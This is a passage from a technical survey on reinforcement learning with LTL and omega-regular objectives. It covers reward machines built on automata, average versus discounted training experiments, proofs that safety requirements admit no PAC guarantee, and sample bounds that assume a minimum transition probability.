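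A reward based on states and actions can still fail to express a requirement. Le and colleagues give an example in which one action leads with probability p₁ to a state where the desired event happens at every step. The other action waits, and the event then happens at each step with probability 1 − p₂. If both p₁ and p₂ are 1, waiting never succeeds, so a memoryless reward must give less reward for waiting than for the state where the event always happens. If both are slightly below 1, waiting is certain to succeed and the first action may fail, but the average rewards barely change, so the first action still has the higher average. Unlike the petrol-station requirement, this one does not depend on anything that happened early in the run, so the difficulty comes from not knowing the probabilities.

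### Rewards attached to an automaton

Most methods for LTL combine the environment with an automaton for the formula and attach rewards to the automaton's transitions. Whether this can work depends on the type of automaton. A Rabin automaton has one or more pairs of "red" and "green" sets of states. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the red set only finitely often and the green set infinitely often. Researchers first tried using these automata directly because they were already standard for MDPs with known probabilities. *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022) proves that no such reward scheme can work for all Rabin automata.

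Suppose a robot must eventually stay in room 1 or room 2 forever. An automaton with two states, one for each room, can express this as a Rabin condition. "Always go to room 1" and "always go to room 2" both satisfy the requirement, so both must earn the maximum reward. With discounted or limit-average rewards, if two memoryless policies are optimal, then a policy that tosses a coin to choose between them at every step is also optimal. But a robot following that policy keeps changing rooms forever, so it never meets the requirement.

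The theorem covers every way of adding up rewards for which mixtures of optimal memoryless policies remain optimal. It holds even if the rewards contain parameters tuned to the environment. The problem disappears if the automaton has a third state that a run visits infinitely often exactly when it keeps switching rooms, since a reward can then distinguish settling from switching. Hahn and colleagues list several types of automaton that allow a translation. One is a class of Büchi automata, which accept a run if it takes certain "accepting" transitions infinitely often. This class can express every omega-regular objective.

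The same group had proposed a scheme for these automata in 2019. Each time the run takes an accepting transition, it continues with some probability κ and otherwise jumps to an artificial target state, where it stays. The learner maximises the probability of reaching the target, which equals the limit-average reward if the target gives a reward of 1 per step and all other states give 0. A run with n accepting transitions reaches the target with probability 1 − κⁿ, and a run with infinitely many reaches it with probability 1. As κ approaches 1, the probability of reaching the target therefore approaches the probability of satisfying the requirement.

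Hahn and colleagues acknowledge that the right value of κ is unknown. For "never fail", every safe step is an accepting transition, and the probability of reaching the target equals the value under Bozkurt and colleagues' two-discount scheme with γ_B = κ. At κ = 0.99, the learner therefore again prefers option B, which is certain to fail. The κ needed to rank A first depends on B's unknown failure rate. Choosing κ thus poses the same problem as choosing a discount factor, even though the final reward is a limit average.

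### Recording the transitions seen so far

Le and colleagues resolved the open question in 2024. For every omega-regular objective, they construct a reward machine with no parameter to tune, whose limit-average reward preserves optimality. The machine records the transitions that have occurred and rewards the agent for staying in a part of the environment where, according to that record, the desired event must keep happening. It gives no reward for the event itself.

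The construction uses the product of the environment and an automaton for the objective. An end component is a set of product states with a set of permitted actions for each state. These actions never lead out of the component, and they can lead from any state in it to any other. With probability 1, a run eventually stays in one end component and takes all of that component's transitions infinitely often. The component is accepting if such a run satisfies the objective.

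Suppose first that the designer knows which transitions are possible, but not how probable they are. A reward of 1 for every step in an accepting component is not sufficient, because an agent can stay in the component without visiting all of its states. For example, suppose an agent in state 1 can either stay there or go to state 2 and back, and the objective is to visit state 2 infinitely often. The two states form an accepting component, so an agent that stays in state 1 forever would earn the full reward without meeting the objective.

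Le and colleagues solve this by using only simple accepting components, which permit exactly one action in each state. An agent that follows the permitted actions therefore keeps visiting the whole component. Every accepting component contains a simple one, because a designer can remove surplus actions one at a time while keeping a path to an accepting state. The designer lists enough simple components to cover every state that belongs to one, and assigns each of these states to the first component on the list that contains it. The machine gives a reward of 1 for each step in an assigned state. If the agent takes an action other than the permitted one, the machine moves to a sink and gives a reward of 0 from then on.

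Unlike in the two-state safety machine, the reward no longer equals the probability of success for every policy. A policy that satisfies the objective but departs from the permitted actions may earn nothing. Two inequalities are enough:

- No policy has a limit average above its own probability of satisfying the objective.
- For every policy π, some policy π′ has a limit average at least as high as π's probability of satisfying the objective. It follows π until it reaches an assigned state, and takes the permitted actions from then on.

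A policy with the highest limit average therefore satisfies the objective with at least that probability, and by the second inequality no policy can do better. By the same reasoning, a policy within ε of the highest average is within ε of the highest probability of satisfying the objective.

In reinforcement learning, the designer usually does not know which transitions are possible. The full machine therefore keeps three things in memory: the automaton's current state, the set E of product transitions seen so far, and a flag that is either "on course" or "off course". At each step, the machine computes the simple accepting components as if E contained every possible transition. It gives a reward of 1 if the current state belongs to one of these components and the flag is "on course". A wrong action in such a state changes the flag to "off course". A new transition is added to E and resets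 the flag to "on course", because it can change which components exist.

The map can be wrong for a while. In the patrol version of the staircase example, if a robot has taken the short route a few times without falling, its record makes that route look like a safe loop, and the machine gives a reward of 1 for following it. But a robot that keeps using the route will eventually fall, with probability 1. The automaton's memory then changes permanently to "failed", and every later step gives a reward of 0. In general, repeating an action forever reveals all of its possible outcomes with probability 1, so a component that only appears to be closed cannot keep yielding reward indefinitely.

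Conversely, a policy that enters a genuine accepting component and follows the permitted actions reveals all of that component's transitions after finitely many steps. From then on it receives a reward of 1 per step, and the earlier steps without reward do not affect the limit average. Under a discounted reward, those early steps would reduce the return, and the delay could be arbitrarily long when some transitions are rare.

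This also explains how the machine handles rare events. It only has to establish that the desired event can happen, so it gives the full reward for waiting once the waiting action has produced the event and returned to its starting point, whether the event happens every second step or once in a million.

### The petrol station, step by step

In the petrol-station example, a car at home can wait or drive to the station, and from the station it can drive home. The car must visit the station exactly once. The automaton tracks whether it has made no visits, one visit, or more than one. The product has only one accepting end component, which consists of waiting at home after one visit.

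The machine starts with an empty record. Suppose that the car waits, drives to the station, returns and then waits for ever.

| Step | Visits so far | Action | Reward | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | wait at home | 0 | waiting here is not accepting |
| 2 | none | drive to the station | 0 | the record contains no accepting component |
| 3 | one | drive home | 0 | the record contains no accepting component |
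| 4 | one | wait at home | 0 | this step adds the accepting loop to the record |
| 5 onwards | one | wait at home | 1 | the car stays in the recorded loop |

The limit average is 1, and the four steps without reward don't affect it. A car that never visits the station gets a reward of 0 at every step. If a car drives to the station a second time, the count moves to "more than one" and can never return to "one", so all later rewards are also 0.

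A designer who knew the layout could have written a machine with three memory states for this task. The general construction needs far more, because it uses a separate memory state for every possible record. With two places, three counts and two actions, a record can contain any of 24 transitions, so there are 2²⁴, or about 17 million, possible records. Combining these with the three counts and the two flag values gives about 100 million memory states. This number grows exponentially with the number of possible transitions.

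A program need not store the whole machine, because the record only grows and a single run here passes through at most 25 versions of it. The machine's size still matters for learning, because a standard algorithm treats the same place with two different records as unrelated states. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the machine needs only one more memory state than the automaton, and Le and colleagues give a version that a computer can construct in polynomial time. They also give an algorithm that learns in the limit from the resulting rewards.

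### Average and discounted training compared

The clearest experimental comparison concerns a narrower class of tasks. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn in a single run without resets. They assumed that the agent can get from any state of the environment to any other, and they considered only "absolute liveness" requirements, which a run can still satisfy after any finite beginning. "Dock infinitely often" qualifies, but "never fall" does not, because one fall violates it permanently. The closest requirement that qualifies is "eventually stop falling", F G(not fallen), which allows any finite number of falls.

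Under these assumptions, a reward of 1 for each accepting transition is almost enough. The proof against label-only machines relies on a dead end, which makes one option succeed with probability slightly below 1. When the agent can always return to every state, there are no dead ends, and the best achievable probability of meeting such a requirement is either 0 or 1, so the reward only has to separate success from failure.

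The automaton can still get stuck, even if the environment cannot. If the requirement is to settle in one of two rooms, for example, a Büchi automaton may commit to room 1 and be unable to switch to room 2. Kazemi and colleagues therefore add an action that returns the automaton to its starting state without moving the robot. Each reset carries a penalty, so that the agent does not keep resetting the automaton forever. Their proof uses a penalty larger than 1/f, where f is a lower bound on how often resets occur under memoryless policies on the product that keep using them. This bound depends on the transition probabilities, so the method also has an unknown parameter.

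The agent learns with differential Q-learning, a version of Q-learning for average rewards. It keeps a table of action values Q and an estimate r̄ of the best achievable average reward. When action a in state s earns a reward r and leads to state s′, the algorithm computes the error

d = r − r̄ + max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a),

where the maximum is over the actions available in s′. It then raises Q(s, a) by a small multiple of d and r̄ by a smaller one. Subtracting r̄ at each step takes the place of discounting and keeps the values finite.

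Kazemi and colleagues compared their average-reward method with two discounted ones, the 2019 jump-to-target scheme and the two-discount scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues, on ten benchmark environments with between 4 and 2,592 states. In the first experiment, where no method could reset the environment, they trained each method on each benchmark with 200 random combinations of settings, for 10 million steps per combination. The discount factors ranged from 0.99 to 0.99999. On every benchmark, at least one combination for the average-reward method produced a policy that met the requirement with probability 1, but on many of the benchmarks no combination for the discounted methods did.

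This result does not isolate the effect of discounting. Only the average-reward learner could reset its automaton, so the other two may have failed because their automata got stuck. Testing a discounted learner with the same reset action would have separated the two explanations. The result also shows that good settings exist for the average-reward method, but not that they are easy to find.

In the second experiment, the discounted methods could reset the environment regularly, but the average-reward method still could not. The researchers tuned all three methods by hand to minimise training time and used a model checker, a program that computes exact probabilities, to confirm that the resulting policies were optimal. The table gives training times in seconds, averaged over five runs, for five of the ten benchmarks.

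| Benchmark | States in environment | States in product | Average reward, no resets | Jump to target, with resets | Two discounts, with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozenSmall | 16 | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| windy | 123 | 366 | 1.40 | 1.81 | 2.61 |
| adverse | 202 | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
| doublegrid | 1,296 | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| busyRingMC4 | 2,592 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

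Across all ten environments, the average-reward method was fastest on three, tied on one, second on three and slowest on three, including the two largest. These results give no general reason to prefer average rewards for speed when resets are available. The method's advantage is that it also works when resets are impossible, as they may be for a physical robot.

### Adding a second goal

*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to agents that must first satisfy a requirement with the highest possible probability and then earn as much average reward as they can.

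The best policy may need unlimited memory, even in an environment with only two rooms. Suppose a robot has to visit room 1 infinitely often but earns a reward of 1 per step only for staying in room 2. If it stays in room 2 for k steps between visits to room 1, its average reward is k/(k + 2). This approaches 1 as k grows but is less than 1 for any fixed k. To average exactly 1, the robot has to make its visits ever rarer, which requires it to keep track of a number that grows without limit.

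Kazemi and colleagues accept a policy within ε of the best. Their reward machine has one extra bit of memory. The agent collects the task reward most of the time, but at each step, with a small probability β, the bit switches and lowers all rewards until the agent takes an accepting transition. This tests at random moments whether the agent can still make progress on the requirement. If β is small enough and the penalty for resets is large enough, the best policy for this machine satisfies the requirement with the highest possible probability and loses at most ε in task reward. Both thresholds again depend on the environment.

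They tested the method on seven small environments with between 2 and 28 states. The learned policies met the requirement with probability 1 in all seven. In the two-room example, the average reward was 0.999 out of a possible 1. In the other six, the best possible average was 0. The results were between −0.001 and 0.004 in five of them and −0.1 in the sixth. The values slightly above 0 are presumably estimation noise. Training took two seconds or less in each environment.

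### Requirements as constraints

A designer may also want to maximise the probability of one requirement while keeping the probability of another above a threshold. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints*, give an example in which a cautious action is always safe and reaches the target half the time, while a bold action enters an unsafe state with probability 0.4. The bold action is better under the single formula "reach the target and stay safe". If the designer instead maximises the probability of reaching the target while keeping the probability of staying safe at 90% or more, the best policy takes the bold action with probability 1/4, which makes the risk exactly the 10% allowed.

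In other cases the agent has to randomise once and then keep to its choice. Suppose the objective is for an event to happen infinitely often, and the constraint is that, with probability at least 0.9, it happens only finitely often. In Wagner and colleagues' deterministic example, a policy that randomises at each step with fixed probabilities satisfies one of these two conditions with probability 1 and the other with probability 0. If the agent instead tosses a biased coin at the start and follows one of two fixed policies from then on, it can meet the constraint and achieve the objective with probability 0.1. Wagner and colleagues prove that a mixture of two such policies, each of which may also track the automata's states, is always enough for an optimal solution. When the threshold is 100%, a single policy is enough.

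Solving a constrained limit-average problem can give the wrong answer if the objective and the constraint are each turned into a separate machine using the construction of Le and colleagues, because each machine gives reward only for its own chosen components. Suppose an agent can move freely between two states, with the objective of visiting state 1 infinitely often and the constraint of visiting state 2 infinitely often with probability 1. Alternating between the states satisfies both, but the machine for the constraint may reward only an agent that settles in state 2 for good, and such an agent fails the objective.

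Wagner and colleagues fix this by coordinating the two machines. The machines share a record of the transitions seen so far, and the agent uses additional actions to announce the component where it intends to stay, which may be accepting for the objective, the constraint or both. If it is accepting for both, the agent has to head alternately for a state that counts towards the objective and one that counts towards the constraint, and both machines give a reward of 1 while it does so. If the agent leaves the announced course, both rewards stop until it sees a transition that is not yet in the record.

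An optimal policy for this constrained limit-average problem is also optimal for the original one, whatever the transition probabilities. The designer can therefore state a limit such as "at least 90% of runs never enter an unsafe state" exactly, without choosing a discount factor or penalty. Learning such a policy is at least as hard as learning without the constraint, so this problem has no PAC guarantee either.

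## Why can no fixed number of samples guarantee a near-safest policy?

A learner that does not know the transition probabilities has to estimate them, and its estimates are always slightly wrong. If the objective is discounted reward, a small enough error leads to a policy only slightly worse than the best, but if the objective is to never fail, the same error can lead to a policy that is certain to fail when a perfectly safe one was available.

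### Small errors under discounting

Suppose every transition probability in a learner's model of the environment is within η of the true one. Alur and colleagues call a specification robust if, for every environment and every ε > 0, there is an η > 0 small enough that an optimal policy for the model is within ε of optimal in the real environment.

Discounted reward is robust because of a result called the simulation lemma, which Alur and colleagues credit to Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh. To see why it holds, fix a policy and let D be the largest difference, over all states, between its true value and its value in the model. Suppose that the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the learner knows them. The two values can differ at a state for two reasons:

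- The next state has different probabilities. At most S probabilities are wrong by at most η each, and whatever one next state gains, the others lose. The values of these states lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so this contributes at most γSη/(2(1 − γ)).
- The values of the next state already differ, by at most D. Discounting reduces this contribution to γD.

Therefore D ≤ γSη/(2(1 − γ)) + γD, which gives

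D ≤ γSη / (2(1 − γ)²).

The model may overestimate its own best policy by up to D and underestimate the truly best policy by up to D, so the learner loses at most 2D by choosing the model's best policy.

A PAC guarantee follows. To keep the loss below ε, the learner needs η = ε(1 − γ)²/(γS). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an observed frequency, then shows that

S³Aγ² · ln(2S²A/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ)⁴)

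samples from a generative model are enough, divided equally among all pairs of states and actions. The best algorithms need far fewer, but even this crude count doesn't depend on any transition probability.

### A tiny error that reverses the choice

Alur and colleagues adapt an example by Littman and colleagues to show that, for safety, no fixed level of accuracy in estimating transition probabilities is enough to guarantee a near-safest policy. An agent has two actions in its starting state. "Stay" keeps it there with probability p₁ and otherwise causes a failure. "Leave" causes a failure with probability p₂ and otherwise takes the agent to a refuge where it is safe for ever.

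In the real environment, p₁ and p₂ are both 1, so an agent that always stays never fails, and an agent that leaves fails at once. Suppose the learner's model sets both probabilities to 1 − η. In this model, an agent that always stays will eventually fail, while one that leaves immediately has a probability η of reaching the refuge, so the optimal policy is to leave. In the real environment, leaving reduces the survival probability from 1 to 0, however small η is.

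Discounting removes the problem. Let the reward be 1 for each step that begins outside the failure state, with γ = 0.99 and η = 10⁻⁶. Staying is worth 100 in the real environment and 99.99 in the model, and leaving is worth about 1 in both, so the learner correctly chooses to stay.

This example does not yet prove that learning is impossible, because only one of the two possible mistakes causes a large loss. If the real environment has the tiny risks and the model does not, the learner stays and survives with probability 0, but even the best policy survives with probability only η. A learner that rounded tiny probabilities to zero would therefore do well in both environments. To rule out every algorithm, a proof needs two environments that produce the same data but require different policies, with a large loss in each for choosing the wrong one.

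### Two rooms and a hidden fault

Alur and colleagues use such a pair to prove that no PAC algorithm exists for safety specifications. Their example can be described with a robot that starts in room 1, where it can either stay for another step or move permanently to room 2. One room has a fault that destroys the robot with probability p at each step it stays there, and the other room is perfectly safe. The two environments differ only in which room has the fault, and in each the best policy never fails.

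Suppose a PAC algorithm existed. It would output one policy per step. Under Alur and colleagues' variant of the guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most N of these policies would be bad, meaning more than ε below optimal. Take any ε below 1/2 and let δ be 0.1.

1. No policy is within ε of optimal in both environments. Let q be the probability that a policy keeps the robot in room 1 for ever as long as no fault occurs. If the fault is in room 2, the robot survives only by never moving, so the policy's value is q. If the fault is in room 1, a robot that never moves is eventually destroyed, so the value is at most 1 − q. The two values add up to at most 1, so they cannot both be above 1/2.
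2. Run the algorithm for 2N + 1 steps in a third environment, where neither room has a fault. Each policy it outputs is bad for at least one of the two faulty environments. Out of 2N + 1 policies, it is therefore impossible that at most N are bad for the first and at most N are bad for the second. The probabilities of these two events add up to at most 1.
3. Choose p so small that (1 − p)²ᴺ⁺¹ is at least 0.9. In either faulty environment, the fault then stays hidden for all 2N + 1 steps with probability at least 0.9. The PAC guarantee also holds with probability at least 0.9, so both happen together with probability at least 0.8.
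4. Every sequence of observations without a fault is at least as likely in the third environment as in the faulty ones. Each of the two events in step 2 therefore has probability at least 0.8 there. Together they add up to at least 1.6, which contradicts step 2.

The proof works because the algorithm has to commit to N before anyone chooses p. If N is a million, a fault with a probability of one in 20 million per step will usually leave no trace in the data. More computing power or better exploration would not change that. A generative model would not help either, because even if the learner could place the robot in either room at will, it would still have to wait for the fault to occur.

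Alur and colleagues add that a modified proof covers reachability. The theorem also rules out a PAC guarantee for limit-average rewards, because running a PAC algorithm for them on the product of the environment and the two-state machine for "never fail" would give a PAC algorithm for safety. The problem arises even for memoryless rewards, which are enough to express safety in the two-room example because a destroyed robot stays destroyed.

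### The formulas that can be learned

Yang and colleagues proved a sharper theorem for all of LTL. A formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H steps of a run always decide whether the run satisfies it. The formula XX(drop), which requires a robot arm to drop an item at exactly the second step, is finitary, but "never fall" and "eventually dock" are not.

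*Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) calls this a "surprising negative result", although there were earlier signs of it. *On the Learnability of General Reinforcement-learning Objectives* (Yang, 2025) mentions three groups that had reported slow learning for requirements on infinite runs, and the environment by Littman and colleagues.

For a finitary formula, an engineer can construct a learning algorithm from known parts. The first step is to convert the formula into an automaton that reaches an accepting state within H steps exactly when the run satisfies the formula. The learner then works in the product of the environment and the automaton, with a reward of 1 for reaching the accepting state and 0 for everything else. The expected total reward over H steps equals the probability of satisfying the formula, so any PAC algorithm for episodes of length H will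 do. Yang uses one by Dann and colleagues, whose sample count grows as

(SAH³/ε² + S²AH⁴/ε) · log(1/δ),

up to further logarithmic factors. Here S is the number of states in the product. The automaton can be very large, in the worst case doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but its size never depends on the transition probabilities.

The same idea explains why discounted reward is learnable even though it depends on an infinite run. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, two runs that agree for their first 459 steps differ by at most 1 in their total reward, out of a possible 100. For any required accuracy, a fixed number of initial steps is therefore enough to determine the total. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) showed in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* that an objective is PAC-learnable if it is continuous in this sense and a program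 can compute its value to any accuracy. "Never fall" is not continuous, because two runs can agree for any number of steps and still have values of 1 and 0.

### A lower bound of about 1/p samples

For non-finitary formulas, Yang and colleagues derive a minimum number of samples that depends on a transition probability p. Their construction also uses two environments. Suppose a robot stands in a lobby with two doors, one leading to the dock and the other to the stairwell. At each step it tries one of the doors, which opens with probability p. When a door opens, the robot goes through and cannot return. The environments differ only in which door leads to the dock. In each, the best policy is to always try the door to the dock, which gets the robot there with probability 1.

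The bound follows in three steps, for any ε and δ below 1/2.

1. Some door eventually opens with probability 1, and both doors are equally likely to open when tried. A run that ends at the dock in one environment would end in the stairwell in the other. The two values of any policy therefore add up to exactly 1, so no policy is within ε of optimal in both.
2. If no door opens in any of the N samples, the data are equally likely in both environments. The algorithm's chances of choosing a good policy in the two environments then add up to at most 1, so in at least one of them it chooses a bad policy with probability at least 1/2.
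3. The probability that no door opens in N samples is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. In that environment, the algorithm therefore fails with probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ/2, and a PAC guarantee requires this to be at most δ.

Solving (1 − p)ᴺ/2 ≤ δ for N gives

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

When p is small, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about ln(1/(2δ))/p. This grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no fixed number of samples is enough, even one exponential in S or 1/ε.

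| Probability p that a door opens | Minimum samples for δ = 0.1 | Minimum samples for δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 160 | 390 |
| 0.0001 | 16,000 | 39,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1.6 million | 3.9 million |

The bound does not depend on ε, so accepting a worse policy does not reduce these numbers. The bound does fall as δ increases, reaching zero at δ = 1/2 because a learner can then guess which door is right without taking any samples. For this pair of environments, the bound is exact apart from rounding, because a learner that tries the left door N times and guesses if it never opens makes a mistake with probability (1 − p)ᴺ/2.

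The same bound applies to "never fall", since the robot in this example avoids the stairwell exactly when it reaches the dock. To extend the bound to every other non-finitary formula, Yang and colleagues show that each has a run that repeats a finite pattern for ever, but whose outcome would change if it continued differently after any number of repetitions. For some formulas the repeating run satisfies the formula and the alternative violates it, while for others the reverse holds. The proof builds an environment in which the agent repeats the pattern until, with probability p, it leaves for one of two regions. Its action determines whether it enters the region that continues the pattern or the one that contains the alternative. Choosing the better action is then equivalent to the two-door problem.

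### What happened to existing algorithms

Yang also reports experiments that tested whether existing LTL algorithms need more samples when p is smaller. One of the algorithms was the two-discount method of Bozkurt and colleagues, and the first test environment was a version of the two-door problem. The experimenters used five values of p, evenly spaced on a log scale from 0.1 down to 0.001, and 21 sample budgets from 10 to 100,000. For each of the 105 combinations, they trained the algorithm repeatedly and recorded how often the learned policy was within ε = 0.1 of optimal, stopping when the estimated standard deviation of this success rate was at most 0.01.

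With Bozkurt and colleagues' method, the success rate rose from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve for every value of p, but it rose later when p was smaller. The number of samples needed for a success rate of 0.9, which corresponds to δ = 0.1, increased as p fell. Results were similar for the other algorithms and in a second environment, a grid world with p between 0.6 and 0.9 and budgets of 3,540 to 90,000 samples. Some of the grid-world tests had to be extended to 150,000 samples.

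Yang describes the growth as exponential, but the lower bound grows only in proportion to 1/p. For δ = 0.1, it rises from about 15 samples at p = 0.1 to about 1,600 at p = 0.001. A lower bound does not limit how many samples a particular algorithm uses, so an inefficient algorithm could need exponentially many. The simple strategy of trying one door shows that the problem does not require that many. If the number of samples had doubled each time 1/p increased by 10, it would have doubled 99 times over the range tested, far exceeding the budget of 100,000. Yang probably calls the growth exponential because of how the tests were spaced. When p falls by a constant factor from one test to the next, a count proportional to 1/p rises by a constant factor each time, which looks like exponential growth from test to test.

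The growth matters in practice because an engineer does not know which curve applies to a given environment. 10,000 samples may be more than enough for one environment and far too few for another with the same states and actions.

### Changing the environment as well as the reward

The translations discussed so far mostly change the reward. A designer can also change the environment the algorithm learns in. For example, the 2019 scheme of Hahn and colleagues adds a state that the agent jumps to at random. Alur and colleagues call a change to the environment a step-wise sampling-based reduction if a program can simulate the new environment without knowing P, using at most one step of the original environment for each step of the new one. The reduction also includes a rule that converts each policy for the new environment into one for the original. The product construction is a simple example.

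PAC algorithms generally find policies that are only nearly optimal. A useful reduction must therefore also be robust, meaning that for every ε above zero there is some ε′ above zero such that any policy within ε′ of optimal for the new task converts into one within ε of optimal for the original. Alur and colleagues prove that no robust step-wise reduction turns every safety task into one that has an optimal policy and a robust objective, such as discounted reward.

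The proof reuses the choice between staying and leaving. Let M be the environment without risks and M′ the one where both probabilities are 1 − η. A reduction has no access to P, so it makes the same changes to both environments. Suppose the reduction is robust and leads to a robust objective.

1. M and M′ differ by at most η in each transition probability, and so do their converted versions.
2. The new objective is robust. For small enough η, an optimal policy for the converted M′ is therefore within ε′ of optimal for the converted M.
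3. The reduction is robust, so the same policy, translated back, is within ε of optimal in M. It has to stay with high probability.
4. A robust reduction also preserves exact optimality, so the translated policy is optimal in M′ as well. It has to leave at once, and it is therefore certain to fail in M.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other for any ε below 1.

For discounted rewards in a finite environment, a similar argument rules out even reductions that preserve only exact optimality. Such a task always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless, and only finitely many policies are of this kind. At least one of them must therefore be optimal in the converted M′ for arbitrarily small η. Discounted values change continuously with the transition probabilities, so that policy is also optimal in the converted M. The policy that the reduction translates it back to would then have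 to be optimal in both M and M′, which is impossible.

The translation to limit-average rewards is consistent with the theorem because limit-average reward is not a robust objective, even though the translation is a robust reduction with ε′ = ε. In the same example, staying has a limit average of 1 in M and 0 in M′. The translation therefore preserves the safety specification's sensitivity to small errors, which a translation to discounted reward would have to remove. The same is true of the larger machines in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, which also use limit averages.

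The absence of a PAC algorithm does not by itself exclude a robust reduction, because ε′ in a robust reduction may depend on the transition probabilities, whereas the sample count in a PAC guarantee may not. Alur and colleagues note that their proof of the theorem on reductions extends to reductions that use any bounded number of steps in the original environment for each step in the new one. They left open whether a reduction to discounted reward could succeed with an unbounded number, but simulating even one step of the new environment might then take arbitrarily long.

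### A worst case over all environments

Learning is possible in every environment these proofs describe. In the two-room example with p = 0.01, a few hundred samples from each room will almost certainly reveal the fault. But an algorithm has to choose its number of samples without knowing p. If an engineer can supply a positive lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities, the formula above gives a finite number of samples for the two-door problem, and PAC algorithms exist for reachability in general.

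The length of the mission also matters, as it did for option B. A fault with a probability of one in 20 million per step will probably not appear during two million steps of training. It would destroy about 5% of robots over a million steps in service, but nearly all over a billion. The impossibility result for "never fail" therefore matters most when a system operates for much longer than it trained, or when many copies of it operate at once.

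The theorems also don't predict how well an algorithm performs in a typical environment. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that LTL algorithms without guarantees often work well in practice, even in environments with continuous states. They suggest that realistic environments may have additional structure that makes learning possible.

Palasamudram and colleagues measured how much longer it takes to guarantee a good policy than to find one. Their reachability algorithm works in stages. In stage k, it assumes that every nonzero transition probability is at least 1/2ᵏ and computes upper and lower bounds on the best achievable probability of reaching the target. They ran it ten times on each of nine standard benchmarks. The learned policy's probability of reaching the target settled at its final level by a median of stage 2, where the assumed minimum is 1/4. On one benchmark, a model of processes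 competing for shared resources, the policy was already optimal at stage 2, but the bounds began to converge only around stage 16, where the assumed minimum is about 1/65,000.

Early success of this kind is encouraging, but it is not a guarantee. In the two-room example, a learned policy could also settle early on the faulty room, and its measured survival rate would be 100% until the fault first appeared.

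## What knowledge about the environment makes a finite number of samples enough?

Every proof that no fixed number of samples is enough for "never fall" relies on a danger too rare to appear in the data. An engineer may be able to rule out such dangers by knowing in advance, for example, that every possible event has a probability of at least one in a hundred, or that a run always settles down within a thousand steps. With such knowledge, a learner can give a PAC guarantee, although it may still need an enormous number of samples.

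### A lower limit on the transition probabilities

Let p_min be the smallest nonzero transition probability in the MDP. If p_min is at least 0.01, every possible outcome of an action occurs at least 1% of the time. The chance of missing a given outcome in n tries is then at most 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at 299 tries. To keep this chance below δ, the learner needs

n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − p_min)

tries, or about ln(1/δ)/p_min when p_min is small. A learner that tests many actions has to divide δ among them, but this adds little. Testing a thousand actions with a total error of 5% takes 986 tries of each.

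The engineer doesn't need the exact value of p_min, only a lower bound on it. A bound lower than necessary makes the learner take extra samples, but the guarantee is invalid if the assumed value is above the true p_min. If a room has a one in 20 million chance of a fault per step and the engineer assumes a minimum of 0.01, the learner will almost certainly declare the room safe after 299 steps.

Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, consider this a light assumption in many applications. In chemical reaction systems, for instance, limits on the reaction rates are typically known. They also note that a lower limit is hard to obtain when failures have uncertain causes. Safety engineers often face this difficulty, because the limit has to cover the rarest accident, for which they usually have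 the least data.

According to *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023), Brázdil and colleagues developed an algorithm in 2014 that uses p_min to give PAC guarantees for reachability. Kueffner and colleagues write that this algorithm needs an astronomical number of samples even on toy examples. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) presented the first practical algorithm. It often gave reasonably precise results within minutes, while earlier methods would have taken longer than the age of the universe on systems with a handful of states. It samples until its error estimate is small enough, so the user doesn't know in advance how many samples it will take.

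### Upper and lower estimates

The algorithm of Ashok and colleagues uses bounded value iteration. For each state s, it keeps a lower estimate L(s) and an upper estimate U(s) of the highest probability of reaching the target from s. Both are 1 at the target. In all other states, L starts at 0 and U at 1. The algorithm then repeats four steps.

1. For each action it has tried n times, it takes the observed frequency of each next state and subtracts a margin c = √(ln(2/δ_P)/(2n)), where δ_P is the allowed chance of error for that transition. The result, P̂(s, a, s′), is a cautious estimate of the transition probability. If it is negative, the algorithm uses 0.
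2. The cautious estimates for an action add up to less than 1. The algorithm counts the missing probability as failure in L and as success in U:

   L(s, a) = Σ P̂(s, a, s′) L(s′)

   U(s, a) = Σ P̂(s, a, s′) U(s′) + 1 − Σ P̂(s, a, s′)

3. It sets L(s) and U(s) to the largest values of L(s, a) and U(s, a) over all actions, and repeats steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.
4. If U and L still differ by more than ε in the starting state, it collects more samples.

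Suppose the staircase robot has tried the short route 10,000 times and fallen 200 times. With δ_P = 0.01, the margin is about 0.0163. The cautious estimates are 0.9637 for the dock and 0.0037 for the stairwell, which leaves a probability of 0.0326 unassigned. The lower estimate for the short route is therefore 0.9637. If the algorithm is given the fact that the stairwell is a dead end, the upper estimate is 0.9963. The true value, 0.98, lies between these two estimates. Four times as many samples would halve the gap between them.

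### Loops that keep the estimates apart

The algorithm can never detect from these updates alone that the stairwell is a dead end. A fallen robot stays where it is, so each update sets U(stairwell) to an average of its old value, 1, and the value assigned to the unassigned probability, also 1. U(stairwell) therefore stays at 1 however many samples the algorithm collects, and so does the upper estimate for the short route.

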